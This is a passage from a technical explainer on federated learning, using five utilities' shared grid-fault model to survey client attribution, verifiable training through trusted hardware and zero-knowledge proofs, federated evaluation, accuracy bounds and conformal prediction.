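Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, for a random input paired with the same label. An honest client with many examples of that label pushes the model towards it on both inputs, while an attacker mainly affects the chosen input. With both scores, the method classified 95 to 100% of clients correctly.

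The method requires storing clients' updates, and 150 rounds from 100 clients took 15.22 GB for a small image network. In one test, storing only ten rounds worked nearly as well, with 97% of clients classified correctly. The method also assumes a deliberate attack. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on their ten clients, all of which followed the rules, it flagged none of them because the step that sorts clients into clusters failed with so few. Five utilities would have the same problem, though their engineers could compare the five scores directly. Even a complete set of scores misses indirect influence, such as when Coast's update changes the model that Inland trains in the next round.

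### Training again without a client

The most direct way to find out whether Coast caused the false alarm is to retrain the federation without Coast and run the new model on the same measurements. This leave-one-client-out test accounts for Coast's direct and indirect influence across every round. Testing each of the five utilities takes at least five extra training runs. More are preferable, since the alarm might disappear from a single run by chance.

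The test fails when the model can learn the same thing from either of two clients. Suppose another utility, Harbour, also has salt faults. The model recognises 50% of them if neither Coast nor Harbour takes part, and 90% if either or both do. Leaving out just one of them keeps the rate at 90%, so both appear to have contributed nothing.

Client Shapley values solve this problem. They use the formula behind SHAP with clients in place of measurements, and $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained by the group of clients $S$. Whichever of Coast and Harbour joins first adds 40 percentage points and the other adds none, so each gets the average, 20 points. If the utilities instead used the probability the model gives to the false alarm's label as $v(S)$, the Shapley values would divide that one output among the clients.

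As with SHAP, exact values require a result for every possible group of utilities. Five utilities form 32 groups, including the empty one, and twenty form over a million. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) points out that each group requires rerunning the entire federated training.

Some approximations take less computation. If the aggregator kept the updates, it can recombine them in different groups without retraining. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) describes sampling methods that reduce the number of evaluations from $2^n$ to around $n\log^2 n$, which helps large federations more than small ones. The method in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) needs the server to hold an evaluation set, and the utilities would have to agree on its contents.

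*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) compared several shortcuts with true Shapley values for nine clients on four image datasets. It scored how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

- Recombining the updates in each round gave 0.97 to 1.00.
- A quick form of leave-one-out, which subtracts a client's latest update from the global model without retraining, gave only 0.48 to 0.75.
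- A new score that works with secure aggregation, in which each client's result depends on reports from the others, gave 0.84 to 0.97.

Under secure aggregation, only Coast knows its own update, so the quick form of leave-one-out would require Coast to evaluate its own contribution. The new score avoids this, but it can give credit to a client that adds nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example in which such a client receives a quarter of the credit.

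All these comparisons measured performance on a test set, which is more useful for sharing rewards among clients than for investigating a single mistake. Coast could be the most valuable client in the federation by that measure and still have caused the false alarm.

### Seconds for a ranking, days for a test

| Method | What it needs | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| TraceFL | Client models from one round | 3.7 seconds per output on average |
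| FedDebug | Client models from one round | 1.1 seconds on average to find a suspect client |
| ProToken | Client models from one round | 1.10 to 1.87 seconds for a short reply |
| Influence over stored rounds | Updates from many rounds | Two gradient calculations per stored round |
| Leave-one-client-out | The other clients, with their old data | One full training per client tested |
| Exact Shapley values | Every client, with its old data | Up to 31 full trainings for five clients |

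The TraceFL and ProToken experiments ran on data-centre graphics processors, and a control-room computer would probably take longer. ProToken also repeats its calculation for every token, so a long reply would need more computation than the single sentence in the tests.

A few seconds might be fast enough for some alarms, but a control room would need all five utilities' latest models to do the calculation itself. Otherwise, it would have to send the live event to the aggregator and wait for a reply. The operator would learn the name of a utility, which does not show whether the line is really at fault but might be a hint in a few cases. For example, if the model reports a salt fault at Inland and the ranking points strongly to Coast, the operator at Inland has some reason to suspect that the model is applying a pattern from another grid. None of the tests above measured whether such hints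 improve decisions.

These methods are better suited to the investigation afterwards, when engineers have days to work. The engineers can use TraceFL or the scores from stored rounds to choose a suspect within minutes, then ask that utility to check its labels for similar events. If the utilities still disagree, the engineers can retrain the model without the suspect's data, provided that the other four utilities have kept their original training data.

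## Proving that training and aggregation were done as stated

Attribution methods take the clients' updates on trust. If Coast trained on the wrong year's records, or the aggregator dropped Coast's update without telling anyone, the scores would describe a training run that never happened. To rule this out, a federation has to prove three separate claims:

- The aggregator combined all the valid updates by the agreed rule.
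- Each client produced its update by running the agreed program.
- The data were what the client said they were.

The notary's random-number check, which Rajabi and Toorani proposed for hospitals, proves only that the aggregator added correctly. Proving how a client trained is harder, because the calculation runs on the client's own computers and uses data that nobody else may see. The claim about the data is the hardest to prove, because it concerns events on a real grid as well as a calculation.

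### What trusted hardware can attest

Most of these proofs use hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the administrators. It can also produce an attestation, for which the hardware computes a hash of the program it has loaded, attaches any data the program supplies, and signs the result with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. Before sending anything, Coast could check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published averaging program. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, Coast knows that the aggregator's machine is running that program.

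Attestation leaves several gaps. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *VerifiableFL* that an ordinary attestation describes the program when it starts. It usually doesn't cover the training data, which may not have arrived yet, and it doesn't link the program to the finished model. Attackers can also use side channels, such as timing or patterns of memory use, to work out secrets held inside the protected area. An attacker who obtains the right key this way can forge attestations.

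Protected memory is lost in a crash, so a program has to save its progress elsewhere in encrypted form, and a dishonest server can restart the program from an old copy. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) explains how this could expose clients' updates in training methods that add privacy noise correlated from one round to the next. A server that repeats a round with different clients could use the correlation to work out the earlier noise, subtract it and recover the original updates.

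One proposed defense against a forged saved state is to have randomly chosen clients check the state in every round before the hardware completes the aggregation. Random selection prevents a dishonest server from choosing its accomplices as checkers, and the chance that a forged state passes can be as low as one in 100 million. Having every client check would be impractical with millions of phones, but five utilities could easily do it.

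### A signed record of every step

VerifiableFL links the starting program to the finished model by attesting each step of training as it happens. Local training, adding noise, averaging and updating the global model each run in a separate protected environment. After each step, the hardware signs a record containing hashes of the step's inputs, code and outputs.

An auditor then joins the records into a graph. If $x$ and $y$ are two records, the auditor links $y$ back to $x$ when an output of $x$ is also an input of $y$:

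$$y.\mathrm{in} \cap x.\mathrm{out} \neq \emptyset$$

Suppose Coast's training record for round 7 lists the current global model and Coast's dataset as inputs, and an update as output. If the clients add no noise, the averaging record for round 7 must list the same update among its inputs. Its output leads to a new global model, which must appear as an input in all five utilities' training records for round 8. The auditor follows these links from the finished model back to the start and looks for five kinds of fault:

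- A code hash that is not on the approved list means that someone changed a program.
- An input that matches no earlier output means that someone altered the data between steps.
- A missing step or link can mean that a client skipped the noise or that the aggregator left out a client.
- A dataset hash that changes between rounds means that a client switched or edited its data.
- A dataset hash that is missing from the data-cleaning step's outputs means that the client trained on data it had not cleaned as agreed.

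The auditor needs only the hashes, so Coast doesn't have to reveal its events. Coast hashes the data together with a random value so that no one can guess the data and test the guess against the published hash.

VerifiableFL therefore covers both the aggregator's work and the clients' training. For the data, it proves only that they stayed the same and went through the agreed cleaning program. Each record also proves only that the code produced the result at least once, so a client that disliked the random noise it had drawn could perhaps rerun the step and submit only the record it preferred. The graph would still look complete.

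A normal trusted execution environment prevents tampering and keeps its contents secret. Guo and colleagues propose a version called an exclave, which only prevents tampering. Coast doesn't need to hide its own data from itself. The signing key stays in a separate security processor that software cannot read, so even an attacker who reads everything in the exclave's memory cannot forge a record. The design still assumes that nobody physically extracts the key from the chip.

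The drawback is that whoever runs the aggregator can read every update inside its exclave, so Guo and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation if clients want to keep their updates private.

Exclaves do not yet exist in the intended form. On current AMD processors, a protected program needs a secret key to communicate with the security processor, and removing that requirement means changing firmware that only AMD controls. The prototype instead uses a virtual security chip, which is software running at a higher privilege level in the same protected machine. Guo and colleagues call its guarantees "slightly weaker". This software has its own signing key, so an attacker who extracted the key through a side channel could forge signatures, which is the attack exclaves are meant to prevent. The prototype is therefore better evidence of the design's overhead than of its security.

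The system adds modest overhead. In tests with four clients and six models of up to 124 million parameters, training was 5% to 11% slower than on unprotected machines. Signing a record took 4 milliseconds, although hashing a gigabyte of input beforehand took 687 milliseconds. Verifying each block of data cut the protected disk's sequential read throughput by 62%, but training spends most of its time on other work. With simulated records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, totaling 162 megabytes, an auditor could check every signature and build the graph in 19 seconds.

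### Publishing the program before the data arrive

Google's system for phones, described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), restricts in advance what the server can do with the data. VerifiableFL, by contrast, lets an auditor find out afterwards what happened.

1. Google publishes the programs that will process the data, along with an access policy that specifies which programs may use the data and how many times.
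2. Google adds signatures for the policy and the programs to Rekor, a public log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Anyone can detect an attempt to remove or change an entry.
3. A phone checks the attestation of the "ledger", a service in trusted hardware that holds the decryption keys. It also checks that the ledger's program and the access policy are in the public log.
4. The phone encrypts its data, attaches the policy so that nobody can swap it for another, and uploads both.
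5. The ledger releases the key only to attested programs that the policy allows, and it counts each use.

An outsider can rebuild the programs from their source code and confirm that the hashes match. This requires no access to the server or a participating phone.

The ledger has to count uses because Google could otherwise repeat an analysis with fresh noise and average the noise away. Daly and colleagues describe, for example, a training program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. The system blocks an earlier restart because that would release the model from round 200 again with different noise. The ledger runs as several copies that must agree, so a single crash does not destroy the keys or the record of past uses.

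Eichner and colleagues attest only the server, because suitable hardware is not widely available on phones. Google publishes the phone software's source code, but a modified phone could still upload anything. In the version of the system where phones do the training, the attestation therefore covers only what the server does with the updates they upload.

Attestation can cover more in Gboard's newer training system, in which phones upload encrypted training data. The access policy contains the complete training program, and the server runs both the training and the averaging in trusted hardware. However, the operator may supply settings while the program runs, as well as an unpublished function that transforms each user's data separately. This doesn't weaken the differential privacy guarantee, which holds whatever any one user's data look like, but an auditor who can't see what the function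 does can't determine exactly how the model was trained.

### Google's use for analytics and for training

Google first used the system for analytics, which means computing statistics across many phones without training a model. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes using it to find common words missing from Gboard's dictionaries. The system found 3,600 in Indonesian in two days, while a run of the previous method took weeks. It also put a tighter limit on what a prying server could learn. The old method guaranteed only an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per phone per day ($e^{\varepsilon} \approx 22{,}000$), while the new one guarantees ln 3 per week ($e^{\varepsilon} = 3$) if the hardware is secure.

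Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a more elaborate form of analytics. A language model inside the trusted hardware reads people's exchanges with AI tools and answers questions such as whether the user is frustrated, and only totals with noise added leave the hardware.

In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage still described training with the system as a plan, but by September 2026 Google was using it to train Gboard's models. One English model took three weeks to train, down from two months for its predecessor, largely because the server no longer had to wait for phones to become available in each round. The models have had at most 10 million parameters so far, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the protected area.

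In May 2026, Google added a cryptographic layer to the analytics system. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers keep finding new side channels, so users' privacy should not depend on hardware alone. Each phone now sends a single encrypted message. The server adds up the encrypted values, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the total, with noise included. The server can never read individual values, even inside the trusted hardware. The attestation remains useful because it shows that the server ran the published protocol.

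The new layer is planned for measuring how well the safety features in Android's SafetyCore service work. It computes totals and does not train models, so Gboard's training system still depends on the hardware to protect each person's data.

Eichner and colleagues suggest that organisations could also process their combined data in trusted hardware instead of training at separate sites. This would make the five utilities' training much easier to verify, but each utility would have to upload the records that show where its grid is weak. The secrecy of those records would depend on the hardware, and Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and processor flaws from the system's guarantees.

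### Checking a sum of hidden numbers

Cryptography can prove that a calculation is correct without relying on a chip manufacturer. The basic tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A client fixes a number and publishes the commitment without revealing the number, and it cannot later claim that the envelope held a different one. A common form, the Pedersen commitment, is

$$C = mG + rH,$$

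where $m$ is the number and $r$ is a random value that hides it. $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which adding is easy but working backwards from $C$ is infeasible.

These commitments can be added together. Suppose three clients commit to 5, 7 and 9 with random values of 2, 4 and 1:

$$(5G+2H)+(7G+4H)+(9G+H)=21G+7H$$

Anyone can add up the published commitments. When the aggregator announces a total of 21 and a combined random value of 7, an auditor can confirm that they match the sum of the commitments without learning any of the individual values (5, 7 and 9).

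A sum is easy to check this way, but many federations also want to discard suspicious updates, which requires comparisons. A zero-knowledge proof can handle these by letting an auditor verify that hidden numbers satisfy a stated equation or inequality without revealing anything else about them.

### Proving that the aggregator excluded outliers correctly

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, designed a protocol that proves both the exclusion of outliers and the average of what remains. Each client scales its update to length 1, publishes a commitment to every number in it and to its original length, and sends the actual values to the aggregator. The aggregator adds the scaled updates to get a reference $\bar w$. It keeps an update $w_i$ if the two point in similar enough directions:

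$$\frac{\langle \bar w, w_i\rangle}{\lVert \bar w\rVert\,\lVert w_i\rVert} \ge \tau$$

The left-hand side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Division and square roots are awkward to prove. Since every $w_i$ has length 1, the aggregator can prove an equivalent condition that uses only multiplication and comparison:

$$\langle \bar w, w_i\rangle^2 \ge \tau^2 \lVert \bar w\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar w, w_i\rangle \ge 0$$

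Suppose an update has just two numbers. Four utilities send (1, 0) and Coast sends (0.6, 0.8), so the reference is (4.6, 0.8) and its squared length is 21.8. With a threshold of 0.903, the right-hand side of the first condition is 17.8. The four similar updates each score 4.6² = 21.2 and stay in, while Coast's update scores 3.4² = 11.6 and is excluded.

The aggregator then commits to a 1 for each update it keeps and a 0 for each it rejects. It proves that each hidden 1 or 0 follows from the comparison, and that the published model is the average of the updates marked 1, restored to their original lengths. Auditors compile the list of submitted commitments themselves, so the aggregator can't simply ignore one.

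The proof would show that the aggregator treated Coast according to the rule. It would not show that the rule was fair to a client with unusual but honest data. Coast could also lose its influence in every round without knowing it, because the protocol hides who was excluded, partly so that attackers can't learn how to stay just inside the threshold. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that publishing the exclusions would make the proofs simpler. Five companies that already know one another might well prefer to publish them.

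The aggregator can read every update, so the protocol keeps updates secret only from auditors and other clients. It provides no evidence of how a client produced its update.

The simpler filter worked well against sabotage. Lesaignoux and colleagues tested it on handwriting, tweets and artificial data, with six kinds of attack and 10% to 40% of clients malicious. Its accuracy averaged 2.67 percentage points below that of ordinary federated averaging without an attack. The gap was 1.82 points for their earlier filter, which is impractical to prove, and 2.82 for taking the median of each weight. On handwriting, the new filter did worst against an attack called Min-sum, which moves a malicious update as far as it can from the attackers' other updates while keeping their overall spread within a limit. With 40% of clients malicious, the filter classified only about 81% of clients correctly under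 this attack.

A prototype generated and checked proofs within minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. Lesaignoux and colleagues also estimated the time per round on a large cloud server.

| Clients | Weights in the model | Making the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
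| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The figure of 147 seconds may be too low. It implies that proving takes only about a third longer with ten times as many weights, but in the prototype the time for the main parts of the proof grew in proportion to the model's size.

### Proving the clients' training

A client could in principle give a zero-knowledge proof that it trained correctly, but the proof would have to cover every calculation in every training step. Guo and colleagues consider this impractical for federated learning because it increases computation by orders of magnitude. A client can instead prove, with less computation, that its update stays within an agreed size. This limits the damage a bad update can do but doesn't show where the update came from.

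Descriptions of such systems sometimes blur this difference. In *zkFL-Health*, Sharma, Petrovic and Kaushik (2025) say at one point that their proposed system for hospitals rejects updates that do not provably come from valid local training. In the protocol, however, each hospital only signs and commits to its update, and the main proof covers the aggregation. The design still combines hardware and cryptography sensibly. Trusted hardware hides the updates from the aggregator's operator, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the average is correct. If the hardware leaked, the hospitals would lose privacy, but the operator still could not prove a false average.

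| Method | Aggregation was correct | Clients trained as agreed | Data were as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiableFL | Yes | Yes | Only that they stayed the same and went through agreed cleaning |
| Google's Gboard training | Yes | Yes, on the server, apart from any unpublished function | No |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | Yes, including the exclusion of outliers | No | No |
| zkFL-Health | Yes | No | No |

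### What the reported times cover

Reported times for these methods range from milliseconds to half an hour, but they are for different tasks. VerifiableFL's 4 milliseconds is the time to sign one record that a program turned certain inputs into a certain output. It excludes the time to run the program and hash the files. The 19-second audit covers every training and averaging step by 100 clients over 1,000 rounds. Lesaignoux and colleagues report 108 seconds for proving one round of filtering and averaging.

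For 100 clients, 1,000 rounds and a model of 100,000 weights, making those zero-knowledge proofs one after another would take about 30 hours and checking them about 2.4 hours. They would also establish less than the 19-second VerifiableFL audit, because they leave out the clients' training. But the proofs don't depend on the hardware. They rely on mathematical assumptions and a reliable list of who submitted what, whereas the audit is worthless if someone can forge the signatures.

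The utilities could run either method when they approve a new version of the model. Neither can run while an alarm is pending, but the control room's computer can check in advance that its model has the same hash as the one that passed the audit.

### Shared ledgers

Some proposals store their evidence on a blockchain, a ledger that several parties hold and extend by agreed rules, so that no single party can rewrite it. In zkFL-Health, a group of hospitals runs the ledger, which contains hashes, commitments, proofs and details of each round, but not the models or medical records. If the five utilities had such a ledger, the aggregator could not replace a record after a false alarm without the others noticing, as long as enough of them remained honest.

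A ledger preserves whatever is entered in it, whether or not it is true. If Coast entered the hash of a mislabelled dataset, the ledger would prove only that Coast had entered that hash. A hash is also of little use once the original file is lost, because nobody can reconstruct the file from it.

Federations may not need a blockchain for this. Google uses a public log with a single operator, and VerifiableFL can keep its signed records on an untrusted server because any change would invalidate the signatures. Five utilities could each keep a copy of the signed records and compare their copies.

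### Valid proofs of a wrong model

Suppose an engineer at Coast labels 200 failing sensors as salt faults before training starts. Coast commits to the dataset, runs the approved program and sends the correct update, and the aggregator averages it by the agreed rule. Every signature, hash and zero-knowledge proof is valid, but the model still learns to mistake failing sensors for salt faults.

Guo and colleagues' system can prove that an agreed filter ran, but not that it caught the mistakes. They do not try to detect data that someone corrupted before training. Sharma and colleagues likewise acknowledge that zero-knowledge proofs establish correct computation, "not data truthfulness". To find the 200 errors, someone would have to compare Coast's labels with its repair records or inspect the sensors.

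Even with correct labels, the model can be wrong because the agreed program gives Coast too little weight or the grid has since changed. A cryptographic proof of a good test result would not show that the model is right either, because the test data could contain the same errors. The proofs do narrow the search for the cause of a false alarm. If they all hold, the engineers can stop suspecting the aggregator's arithmetic and examine the data, the agreed method and the conditions on the grid.

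## Testing a shared model on data no one can pool

Valid proofs do not show that a model labels alarms correctly, so engineers also have to run it on events whose causes they have already established. Five companies hold the data on those events, so engineers have to send the model to each company, which is called federated evaluation.

### Sending the model to the data

Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe an open platform that does this for hospitals.

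1. A committee defines the task, the labelling rules and the measures of success. It supplies programs that prepare the data and compute the scores.
2. Each hospital prepares and labels its own cases and registers the dataset with a central server. The cases stay at the hospital.
3. Developers package their models in a standard format and register them too.
4. Each hospital downloads the models, runs them on its cases and computes the scores.
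5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to send them to the server.

Test scores reveal far less about the hospital's data than training updates do. The hospital's computer also needs no network connection during the test, which makes it easier to see exactly what information leaves the hospital.

The five utilities could work the same way, using events that each kept out of training. A utility with an embarrassing result can withhold it at the last step, so the utilities should agree beforehand that the final report will list missing results.

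### An average can hide a failing site

Suppose a federation has ten sites with equal numbers of test cases. The model is 96% accurate at nine of them and 60% accurate at the tenth. The average accuracy is 92.4%, which looks respectable, but the model mislabels 40% of cases at the tenth site, ten times the rate at the others.

Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) found such differences in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. They used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. The models outline brain tumours on scans. Developers had trained them all centrally, so the results concern testing across sites, not federated training. The team scored the models with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size. Outlines by different experts score about 0.83 against each other.

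The top model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions but lower at some, and the model failed on individual cases even at institutions that had contributed training data. The leading models scored about the same at any given institution, while scores varied far more between institutions. A hospital where the best model performed poorly could therefore expect little improvement from switching to the runner-up.

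Most of the effort went into organisation. Setting up the software took several weeks of emails and video calls, and technical problems kept five institutions from running all the models. The computing was manageable, as running 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model for each patient.

The reference labels also contained errors. One organiser inspected 1,201 cases from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). In 43 of these, the annotator had marked blood as tumour. Excluding the 125 cases hardly changed the results, possibly because the training data contained similar mistakes.

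Comparing the labels with a strong model's output helped locate the errors, as the fifth of cases with the poorest agreement contained 54.4% of them. The utilities could use the same method to decide which events to check against repair records, but they should also check a random sample. If engineers correct a label only when it differs from the model's output, they will miss every error that the model also makes, and the model's measured accuracy will be too high.

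Differences between sites also affect who benefits from a shared model. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, studied 122,251 intensive-care stays in three health systems. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. The ROC-AUC of a conventional tree-based model fell by 0.079 on average when the model moved to another health system, compared with 0.025 for a newer type that learns from sequences of medical events. Models trained on several systems helped most where local data were scarce. Coast may therefore gain the most from the shared model, but it also has the fewest events for testing it.

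### How many cases each site needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe answer without any assumption about how accurate the model is. If $p$ is the true accuracy at a site and $\hat p$ the accuracy on $n$ independent test cases, then

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - p| \ge e\,\big] \le 2\exp(-2ne^2).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $d$, the acceptable risk of being wrong, and solving for $n$ gives

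$$n = \frac{\ln(2/d)}{2e^2}.$$

For a margin of 0.02 at 95% confidence, $e$ is 0.02 and $d$ is 0.05. The numerator is 3.689 and the denominator is 0.0008, so each site needs about 4,612 cases of its own, since Inland's events can't be used to estimate accuracy at Coast. If the utilities want all five margins to hold at once with 95% confidence, $d$ for each site falls to a fifth of 0.05, or 0.01, and each site needs 6,623 cases.

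Coast has 1,000 labelled events. If it keeps 200 of them for testing, its margin is 9.6 percentage points, so with a measured accuracy of 90%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. The formula also assumes that the test cases are independent and typical of future ones. Fifty alarms from one storm provide much less information than fifty from different days.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread in the results. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved a type of bound that uses the spread in the data instead. With $V$ as the sample variance, the two-sided version is

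$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(4/d)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(4/d)}{3(n-1)}.$$

When a model is nearly always right, its results vary little and $V$ is small. At 96% accuracy, $V$ is about 0.038, and the bound needs about 1,710 cases for a margin of 0.02, compared with 4,612 for Hoeffding's inequality. At 60% accuracy, $V$ is 0.24 and the bound needs about 6,240 cases, more than Hoeffding's. But a site with accuracy that low doesn't need a narrow margin, because with only 200 cases Hoeffding's inequality would show that the true accuracy was probably below 70%.

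### When a site should keep its own model

A site could also reject the shared model and use one trained only on its own data. *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?* (Xu and Leung, 2026) presents a benchmark for "receiver-directed" federated learning, in which each site decides what to accept from every other site. A site uses its own data to judge each part of another site's model, then admits the part if it helps, rejects it if it does harm, and abstains if the evidence is unclear.

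The benchmark has 13 simulated hospitals with patient records from two public synthetic datasets, one Canadian and one American. Seven Canadian sites form the majority. Three Canadian and three American sites form minorities, which have only 30 training patients each and a partly different relationship between patients' conditions and their outcomes. Xu and Leung generated the outcomes from a known formula, so they could calculate exactly how much each transfer helped or harmed. Each round had 936 possible transfers, because each of the 13 hospitals could receive any of six model parts from any of the 12 others. The main runs lasted 600 rounds, and Xu and Leung repeated them with 20 random seeds.

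The study compared two versions, or arms, of the same admission rule. The frozen arm evaluates every transfer against the site's model as it stood after 20 rounds of local training, while the current arm uses the site's current model.

Each arm can miss some problems. Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0 and should ideally be 1. Another site's weight is 2.5, and each import moves the receiver halfway towards it. The first import takes the weight from 0 to 1.25, which is an improvement. The second takes it to 1.875, which is worse. The frozen arm keeps comparing with the original 0, so the same import passes every time, and the weight ends up near 2.5, further from the ideal than it began.

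The current arm would detect the overshoot, but it can undervalue a good source. Once a site has gained most of the benefit another site offers, the arm can't detect the small remainder and stops classifying that source as useful.

The results matched these examples. The frozen arm admitted 29% of the transfers that harmed the site's current model, compared with 2% for the current arm. The frozen arm also admitted 77% of the transfers that would have helped the site's starting model, compared with 36% for the current arm.

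### Auditing the finished models

Because neither rule was reliable on both counts, Xu and Leung added an audit after training, using data from patients who played no part in training or in the admission decisions. For each site, the audit calculates a confidence interval for how much the federated model improves on the local one. If the whole interval is above zero, the site deploys the federated model. Otherwise, it keeps its local model. The guarantee holds whatever happened during training, because the audit depends only on the finished models and the new data.

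Xu and Leung ran the audit with 500, 2,000, 5,000 and 20,000 synthetic observations per comparison, using the empirical Bernstein bound. They give no deployment figures for 2,000 observations. The last column gives the number of sites, out of 260 in each arm, whose final model did worse than their local one on a separate test set.

| Audit observations | Deployed, frozen arm | Deployed, current arm | Gain kept | Worse than local (frozen, current) |
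|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | All | All | 100% | 37, 24 |
| 500 | Almost none | Almost none | Not given | Not given |
| 5,000 | 65% | 72% | 98% | 12, 12 |
| 20,000 | 92% | 95% | Over 99% | 30, 20 |

None of the deployed models was harmful on the audit target, the population of simulated patients that the guarantee covers. With 5,000 observations, the audit could reject about a third of the models and still keep 98% of the gain, because most of the rejected models would have helped very little. It approved 93% to 100% of the minority sites' models but only 39% to 51% of the majority sites'. With 20,000 observations, it could confirm much smaller benefits, some of which disappeared on the separate test set.

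The audit also looked for stale transfers, which a site still admitted in the last round although they harmed its final model. The frozen arm had 1,851 of these, of which 355 did more than trivial harm. With 5,000 observations, Hoeffding's bound found 140 of the 355 and the empirical Bernstein bound found 316, with no false accusations. Hoeffding's bound found fewer because it treats every patient as a possible extreme case, when only a few patients could change the result a great deal and most changed it very little.

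In a smaller test with 1.7-billion-parameter language models, the audit approved 68% and 75% of the models after 100 rounds. The audit also raised the average gain, because more of the unaudited models were worse than the local ones.

The benchmark shows why the final check has to be separate from the rules used during training, but its sample sizes are hard to reproduce with real data. The three American sites had a total of 974 records, and only an eighth of each site's patients went to the audit, so the thousands of observations per site must have come from reusing the same patients many times, with a newly simulated outcome each time. Coast can't reuse its patients this way, because each real event has only one cause. With 200 test events, it would probably fail to confirm even a fairly large benefit. The study also covers only one simulated federation, and its guarantee does not extend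 to real patients.

### Listing every label that might be right

An accuracy figure summarizes a model's performance over many alarms but doesn't help an operator judge a doubtful one. Conformal prediction turns the model's output into a set of labels that contains the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%. It works with any model, and a site can calculate the set as soon as the model produces its output.

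Engineers first run the model on calibration events, which are labelled events that they kept out of training. Each event gets a score, commonly 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so a high score means the model did badly. If $n$ is the number of events and $1-\alpha$ the target rate, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. For a new alarm $x$, the prediction set contains every label $y$ whose score is no higher than the threshold:

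$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}$$

For example, nine calibration events might have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. With a target of 80%, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60. For a new alarm, the model assigns probabilities of 50% to a line fault, 42% to a salt fault and 8% to a broken sensor. Each label's score is one minus its probability, so the scores are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.92. The set contains "line fault" and "salt fault", whose scores are at or below the threshold, and the operator can see that the model has not ruled out either.

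In a federation, each client calculates its scores locally and the server finds one threshold for all of them. With $K$ clients and $N$ calibration events in total, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil (N+K)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The true label then falls in the set with a probability between

$$1-\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\alpha+\frac{K}{N+K}.$$

For five utilities with 2,000 calibration events, the upper limit is only 0.25 percentage points above the target. To protect privacy and save bandwidth, clients usually send a compressed summary of their scores, which loosens the guarantee. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the loss. If compression shifts the threshold's position by up to 1% of the events, a 90% guarantee falls to about 89%. *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated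 conformal prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single exchange with the server can be enough.

The guarantee assumes that each new event resembles the calibration events of the client it comes from, and that clients produce new events roughly in proportion to their calibration data. The guarantee fails if a grid changes after calibration. Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the federation as a whole. If Coast accounts for a tenth of the events, the sets could contain the true label 54% of the time at Coast and 94% elsewhere, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

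Coast could avoid this by setting its own threshold with its own events. The promised 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so with 200 events the actual rate would typically be within about two percentage points of it. For sites with too few events, *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) proposes borrowing calibration data from other sites and correcting for differences between sites.

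### Coverage within groups

Coverage is the rate at which prediction sets contain the true label, and it can differ between groups of cases as well as between sites. In *FedCF*, Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues (2025) designed an audit that measures these differences without pooling the data. For instance, the utilities might want to know whether the sets include real salt faults as often when the sensors are old as when they are new.

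1. Each client counts its calibration salt faults for each sensor type and notes how many have "salt fault" in their prediction set.
2. It scales the counts by the size of its calibration set and sends them to the server.
3. The server combines them into a lower and an upper bound on coverage for each sensor type.
4. It subtracts the lowest lower bound from the highest upper bound. The result is the coverage gap.

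If the gap exceeds an agreed limit $c$, FedCF searches for a higher threshold for "salt fault" that brings the gap within the limit. Raising the threshold can only add labels to the sets, so overall coverage never falls.

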